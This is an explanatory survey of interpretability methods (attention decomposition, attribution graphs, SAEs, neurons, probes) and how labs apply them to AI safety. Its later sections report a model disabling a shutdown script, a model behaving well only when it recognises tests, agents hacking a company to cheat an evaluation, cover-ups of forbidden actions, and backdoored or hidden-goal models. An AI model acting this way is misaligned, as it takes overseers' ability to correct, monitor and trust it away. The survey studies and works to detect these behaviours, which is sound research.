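Transcoders replace MLPs with sparse units, so one could try to do the same for attention. The OpenMOSS group at Fudan University developed the best-known method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained it to predict an attention layer's output from its input. Each Lorsa head reads one direction, $w_v$, from the positions it attends to and writes one direction, $w_o$:

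$$z_q = \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}\,(w_v \cdot r_k), \qquad \hat o_q = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_q^{h}\, w_o^{h} .$$

Only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ write anything at a given token. The layers have far more heads than the original layers and eight times as many parameters.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active per token | Separate QK circuits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
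| Pythia-160M | 12 | About 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | About 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

Some of the resulting heads are easy to understand. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads in Llama bring the first number to the final token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three. Across 24 automated comparisons on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were easier to interpret than SAE features in six, harder in three and about as easy in 15.

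He et al. built Lorsa to deal with attention superposition, the hypothesis that models spread a single attention function over several heads. They report that about a quarter of their Lorsa heads correspond to more than one original head. Luger et al. know of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. The two groups may disagree about what counts as an example. Luger et al. want a function that is hard to see in any single head and becomes clear only when several heads are considered together. One Lorsa head that copies "you" draws almost equally on two original heads, but both are recognisable induction heads.

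They also criticise the restriction to a single output direction. Copying an earlier word could be one function, but Lorsa has to split it among many heads, and He and colleagues' examples include separate induction heads for last names, abbreviations and Italian. The QK circuits remain as high-dimensional as in the original, and groups of Lorsa heads share them. Another weakness is that He and colleagues, in their early attempts, found no Lorsa heads that worked together through their queries or keys, as the two heads in ordinary induction do.

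Most Lorsa heads were also never active, which wasted most of the computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that attention outputs occupy only some of the available dimensions, and that starting each group of Lorsa heads in the dimensions an original head uses sharply reduces the number of dead parameters and improves reconstruction.

If both attention and MLPs are replaced, a graph could in principle trace every step through interpretable units. In a later version of the Lorsa paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report clean prompt-independent circuits in a toy transformer. According to the news list for its software package *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's first "complete replacement models", which combine Lorsa with transcoders, date from February 2026. By April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) had announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention,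 and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention units appear as nodes, and selecting one lists the feature pairs that explain where it attends. The announcement includes a new version of the Dallas graph but no replacement or completeness scores. Those scores matter here because approximating attention as well as MLPs can add errors.

Another option is to train the model further so that its attention becomes sparse, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes. Cross-layer transcoders for the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 both had replacement scores above 80%. In the paper's illustrated example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attention-related attribution in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 in the original. This makes attention much easier to read, but the explanation applies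 to the retrained model, and the original may do the task differently.

### Features that were switched off

Even with better treatment of attention, the graphs would still leave out suppressed features. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. The model answered "Basketball" to the first question and responded to the second with an apology.

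The Batkin graph contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user switch these on, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. On the Jordan prompt, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, leaving them inactive or weaker.

An ordinary graph misses this because it omits inactive features. Suppose the conversation adds 3 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, and a known-person feature, when active, subtracts 4. For Batkin, the known-person feature is inactive, so the total is 3 and the "can't answer" feature is active. For Jordan, the total is −1, so the "can't answer" feature is inactive and the graph omits it, along with the −4 edge into it. A reader of the Jordan graph would see how the model arrived at basketball but not why it answered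 at all.

The researchers found the missing features by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people and considering any feature active on at least one prompt in a pair. They then tested the account by changing feature activations in the model. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it express uncertainty. But activating the unfamiliar-name features for Jordan did not produce a refusal, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. The account is therefore probably right about the suppression but incomplete.

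It also suggests how some hallucinations arise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised Karpathy's name but had not learned which papers he wrote. Strongly suppressing these features eventually made the model decline to answer.

Paired prompts work well here because an unknown person is easy to think of. They help less when nobody knows what the model might have done instead. Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph if they suspect it matters, but a dictionary may contain tens of millions of features. They suggest searching for features that a single ablation would switch on. In the invented example, removing the known-person feature would raise the total from −1 to 3. But if two such features each subtracted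 4, removing either one would leave the total at −1, and the search would miss the suppressed feature. Virtual weights do not avoid the problem, because filtering them by co-activation discards this kind of inhibition.

### What neurons and SAEs reveal in these cases

Tracing neurons instead of features still leaves out the QK circuit. Arora and colleagues' RelP freezes attention, and so does the version in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies a grammatical task. RelP therefore gives no credit to a neuron that matters only because it changes where a head attends, although ablating that neuron in the real model would change the output. How much this matters depends on the task. In Pythia-1B, RelP and integrated gradients, which normally leave attention free to change, agreed on 44 of the 50 most important neurons for the grammatical task. Agreement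 would probably be much lower on a task like the multiple-choice question.

Neuron methods can detect suppression when given paired prompts. A neuron with an activation of 0 for Jordan and 5 for Batkin can get a large RelP score, because the score depends on the difference between the two activations. With a baseline of zero, which Arora and colleagues used when they had no pairs, the score is zero. Finding what switched the neuron off is harder. If its gate sum is −3, RelP freezes the gate factor at about 0.05, so whatever closed the gate gets almost no credit.

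An SAE at a single layer can show, without a graph, that a "can't answer" feature is active for Batkin and not for Jordan, and that a "correct answer" feature is active on the 1945 option. But it would not identify the features that suppressed the "can't answer" feature for Jordan, or show that an attention head uses the "correct answer" feature to find the answer.

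## Which approach helps with practical questions

None of these methods gives a full account of a large language model, but someone who wants to know whether a model is cheating on a test may not need one. Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards this view since late 2025. Their main aim used to be complete reverse-engineering, but they now prioritize current AI safety problems.

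### Google DeepMind's reasons

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a new direction in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had measured progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. It came to regard this measure as a mistake because, although a perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, nobody could say what a slightly more accurate SAE could do that the previous one couldn't.

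The team now measures progress with "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. In one test, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Results on proxy tasks can also be misleading. The investigators in this test had access to documents that included some obviously suspicious training texts, so some of the successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search.

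The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, whatever the task. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or shut down, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They reached this explanation without an SAE or a graph, but it may not cover every model. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

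The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers countered this with a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. If $r(x^+)$ is the residual stream on a prompt that suggests a test and $r(x^-)$ is the residual stream on a similar prompt that doesn't, such a vector and its use have the general form

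$$v = r(x^+) - r(x^-), \qquad r' = r - \alpha v ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better, despite all the work that had gone into them.

This kind of steering changes a model without explaining it, so researchers can misread the result. Suppose the vector is $v = e - b$, where $e$ represents awareness of tests and $b$ promotes bad behaviour. Subtracting it gives $r - \alpha e + \alpha b$. The model might then misbehave because the researchers added $b$, even if it would never have done so outside a test. Google DeepMind raises a similar possibility but doubts that it happened here. To rule it out, researchers would want to use SAE features to study what the vector contains and attribution graphs to study which later parts of the model respond to it.

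The team also thinks that complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. SAEs leave large errors, and bigger SAEs keep finding concepts that were previously hidden in those errors. Models often compensate for an ablation, which makes its effect hard to interpret. Models also increasingly work as agents that write long chains of thought and use outside tools, so an action may depend on thousands of tokens that the model wrote earlier. An attribution graph usually explains one token. If each graph took a minute to compute, tracing a 10,000-token chain of thought would take about a week, plus the time needed to read the graphs.

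The team still sees uses for both SAEs and attribution graphs. It considers SAEs powerful for discovering things that nobody has thought to look for. Its doubts concern cases where the concept is already known, as in its own 2025 comparison with linear probes. It also thinks that researchers who already have a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) should use attribution graphs as a standard tool. For practical work, the choice therefore often depends on whether someone else has already done the training.

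### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed CLTs and attribution graphs, has changed its priorities. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team's main aim used to be to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

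Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the chain of thought, the simplest method in the Gemini experiment, would fail if the relevant reasoning never appeared there. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

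The other reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up actions the model was not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" and what in its context led it to act.

Monitoring and investigation need different tools. A monitor has to process huge amounts of text with little compute and only has to flag possible problems, so a probe suits it. An investigator may spend days on one transcript and wants to know what caused what, which is close to what attribution graphs are for. Anthropic's change of priorities is therefore a move away from complete decomposition more than from tracing causes. The team also still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

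### Why some researchers still want mechanisms

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, answered Google DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is really going on in a model, and that deeper understanding is more likely to remain valid when models change. He points to increasingly simple and faithful circuits, including those in weight-sparse models, as evidence of progress. Google DeepMind replies that weight-sparse models show no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to either.

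A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argues more broadly that researchers who work only on problems with a clear benefit within ten years may miss the most important discoveries. The commenter points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that the objection might be right and wants some of the field to continue curiosity-driven research. But it thinks such research is already more popular than its value justifies, and that one more researcher would usually do more good on a practical task.

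"Full understanding" can also mean two things. One is that a single person holds every detail of a model in mind, which nobody will achieve. The other is that a researcher could answer any particular question about the model given enough time. This second aim is much closer to Google DeepMind's, and the main disagreement is whether to develop general methods before choosing the question.

The best practical argument for mechanisms is that they might help predict behaviour that nobody has seen before. testingthewaters points out that one of the original hopes for mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate the problems of future models. A probe needs examples of what it should detect and a steering vector needs a suitable pair of prompts, and nobody can supply these for a problem that nobody has imagined.

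Backdoors are a useful test of this argument. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took their first steering direction from six questions in an earlier Anthropic post, which had reported that simple probes could detect models with backdoors. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user who suspected a backdoor would not know the trigger. The steering could also damage a model's written answers without lowering its score on multiple-choice questions, so someone who checked only those scores might miss the damage.

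This is evidence that simple methods can fail when the cause is unknown, but not that an SAE or a circuit would succeed. A graph of an ordinary prompt would probably not reveal a backdoor either, because the units that respond to the trigger would be inactive. Finding a backdoor without its trigger would require a method that works from the weights or compares the model with an earlier version.

### Neurons as ready-made tools

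Shone and Dunlap tried such a comparison with neurons in the second part of their work at Anthropic. They also tested whether neurons could act as detectors and steering vectors without training.

Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons for a concept, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automatic descriptions, and readings from the J-lens, which lists the tokens a neuron's output promotes. For example, someone who wanted to detect instructions for making weapons could ask the agent for neurons related to weapons, then flag any text that strongly activated them. This requires no labelled examples.

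The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A researcher who has good labels should train a classifier. Neurons are more useful when nobody has yet collected examples of a new kind of harm, as long as the model has neurons for it and their descriptions are good enough for the agent to find them.

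Researchers can steer a model by adding a neuron's output vector $w$ to the residual stream, even when the neuron is inactive. Shone and Dunlap found that this worked about as well as trained methods, even though the vectors are already part of the model and need no extra training. But plain prompting needs no training either, and it did best on the steering benchmark *AxBench*, so matching trained methods doesn't make neurons the best choice for steering.

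Neurons have an advantage for studying finetuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. Finetuning normally starts from the weights of a base model and changes them, so neuron 500 in layer 10 is the same unit in both models, and a researcher can directly compare its weights before and after. The features of two separately trained sparse autoencoders would not match up in this way.

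Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron with its base version in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Some models had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to it. Shone and Dunlap wanted to find the neurons behind each behaviour and build auditing methods that could discover it from the weights. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

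They also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired during pretraining, the initial training on general text. This makes auditing easier, because a description written for a neuron in the base model may still apply after finetuning. But these models had deliberately planted behaviours. An ordinary finetuning run changes many things at once, most of them harmless, so the dangerous change may be harder to pick out.

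Shone and Dunlap's last case study concerned unlearning, or training a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Researchers often judge unlearning by whether the model does worse on a test such as WMDP-cyber, which covers knowledge useful for cyberattacks. A lower score could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model can no longer express it. They examined public models that had undergone unlearning and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where unlearning carried over to new text, it seemed to work like a backdoor, in that the model changed its behaviour when it encountered the forbidden subject.

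The difference between removing knowledge and hiding it matters a great deal for a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker may be able to recover hidden knowledge. The test score alone would not have revealed the problem. Finding hidden knowledge is a better reason to look inside a model than detecting harmful text is, because a trained classifier usually detects harmful text better.

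### Features and graphs in audits

Researchers have already used SAEs to check commercial models. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's testing and behaviour, they compared feature activations on contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. For example, a feature with an activation of 6 on a prompt that looks like a test and 0 on one that doesn't may be involved in recognising tests. A punctuation feature with an activation of 4 on both prompts would be excluded.

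The comparison shortens the list of features, but the researcher has to know what to vary, which gives up some of an SAE's main advantage. Der, Kamath and Thompson report that workarounds like this one had mixed success, and that reading transcripts through SAE features remains unwieldy. A feature found this way can also be the starting point for an attribution graph, in which case the SAE provides a hypothesis for other methods to test.

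The audit of Opus 4.6 also used a newer method, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method trains one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to rebuild the activation from that description. During the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team confirmed its findings with independent methods.

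In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with these autoencoders outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. That removes the shortcut that weakened the earlier hidden-goal test, where a text search could find suspicious documents. The autoencoders' written descriptions are also much easier to read than a list of features. Anthropic acknowledges that the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs are complex and that trained researchers have to interpret them carefully.

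The drawback is that training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being true, so a fluent description may include things the model never represented. The description also doesn't identify the steps that led from the prompt to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had good reason to check their findings by other means, and an SAE feature or a graph could provide such a check.

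Features have also helped explain a specific failure in a research setting. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when a prompt puts them in a harmful context. Accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%, and intervening on a single feature reversed most of the drop. This is strong evidence that the model had the knowledge but was failing to use it, whereas an evaluator who saw only the low score might have concluded that the knowledge was missing. A model that has undergone unlearning may likewise retain knowledge that no longer appears in its answers.

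### What each method costs

Computing a steering vector from a pair of prompts takes two runs of the model. A linear probe requires labelled examples, but once trained it adds almost no computation. In a model with 8 billion parameters and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the probe adds 4,096 multiplications per token to the about 8 billion the model already does.

An SAE takes more computation to train. Suppose a researcher trains one with 65,536 features on 8 billion activation vectors from that model, as many vectors as Bricken and colleagues used for their one-layer model. On an H100 chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second, running the model to collect the activations would take about 90 hours, and training the SAE would take about 18. These are rough estimates for a single layer, but they suggest several SAEs trained at once could share most of the computation.

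Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 H100 hours, 18 times as many as for the 2B version. The larger model has roughly four times as many parameters, and its CLT has two and a half times as many features. Whether the extra compute is worthwhile depends on how often researchers use the CLT. Training the larger CLT adds 3.8 chip hours per prompt if researchers use it on 1,000 prompts, but 380 hours per output if they need to explain only ten. Ameisen and colleagues think CLTs give clear enough circuits to justify the compute.

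Computing the graph took only a minute or two for the largest Qwen model in Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning. Reading graphs takes people much longer. If each graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku takes an hour or two to read and only a quarter of them are informative, an expert needs four to eight hours for each satisfying explanation, before running any interventions to test it.

Reading SAE features can be even slower. At ten seconds each, the 20,000 feature activations on a 400-token reply would take a person more than 55 hours to read. AI agents can do much of this work, which saves time, but someone still has to check their conclusions.

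Neurons need no additional training, and relevance patching can estimate the effect of every neuron on an output with one backward pass. Neurons do not come with descriptions, but the explainer model that Choi and colleagues trained has only 8 billion parameters, so it can write them with little compute. Its descriptions are good enough for a first search, though they missed the role of several neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits.

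More careful descriptions take longer. An agent that spent five minutes on each neuron would need about 38,000 hours to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama, but only about 21 hours for the 257 in the circuit for the Dallas question. So it makes sense to describe neurons only when they turn up in an investigation. The same applies to features, since a CLT with 2 million features has more than four times as many units to describe as Llama.

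For a single question about a new model, neurons take the least compute to start with because they need no extra training. If an open model already has published SAEs or transcoders, those need no further training either, so the choice depends on which units are easier to interpret and which give more accurate answers.

### Choosing a method for a question

The simplest practical question is whether a model is representing a particular concept, and probes are usually the best way to answer it. A recent example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and probes that detect it in real time. Part of the motivation for the work was a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face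 to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

Finding out what finetuning changed is harder, because the auditor may not know which concept to look for. If the base model is available, comparing its neurons with those of the finetuned model is a natural first step. Anthropic has developed "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Its researchers tested them on four auditing tasks, including uncovering secret knowledge and misalignment that came from finetuning. Asking an oracle is convenient, but the auditor still needs to check its answers, even plausible ones.

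To explain a particular output, it makes sense to start by reading the chain of thought and changing the prompt, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini. If several explanations remain, an attribution graph can show which intermediate steps to test in the original model.

No current method can describe what a large model does on all inputs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies the problem in detail, but the researchers had to use a one-layer model. They broke the model down into virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and scored each weight by how much it affects the outputs and whether that effect helps. For larger models, researchers can describe a narrow domain such as addition, or train a sparser model that is easier to understand.

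| Question | Method to try | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a concept present? | A linear probe if there are labelled examples; otherwise neurons or SAE features | The detector may respond to something that merely accompanies the concept |
| What changed after finetuning? | A comparison of each neuron with its base version | The important change may be hard to find among many harmless ones |
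| Why did the model give this output? | The chain of thought and changes to the prompt, then an attribution graph with interventions on the original model | The graph may omit the decisive step or describe a step that only the replacement model takes |
| What does the model do on all inputs? | Fixed weights in a narrow domain, or a small or weight-sparse model | A connection that looks irrelevant on familiar text may matter on an unusual input |
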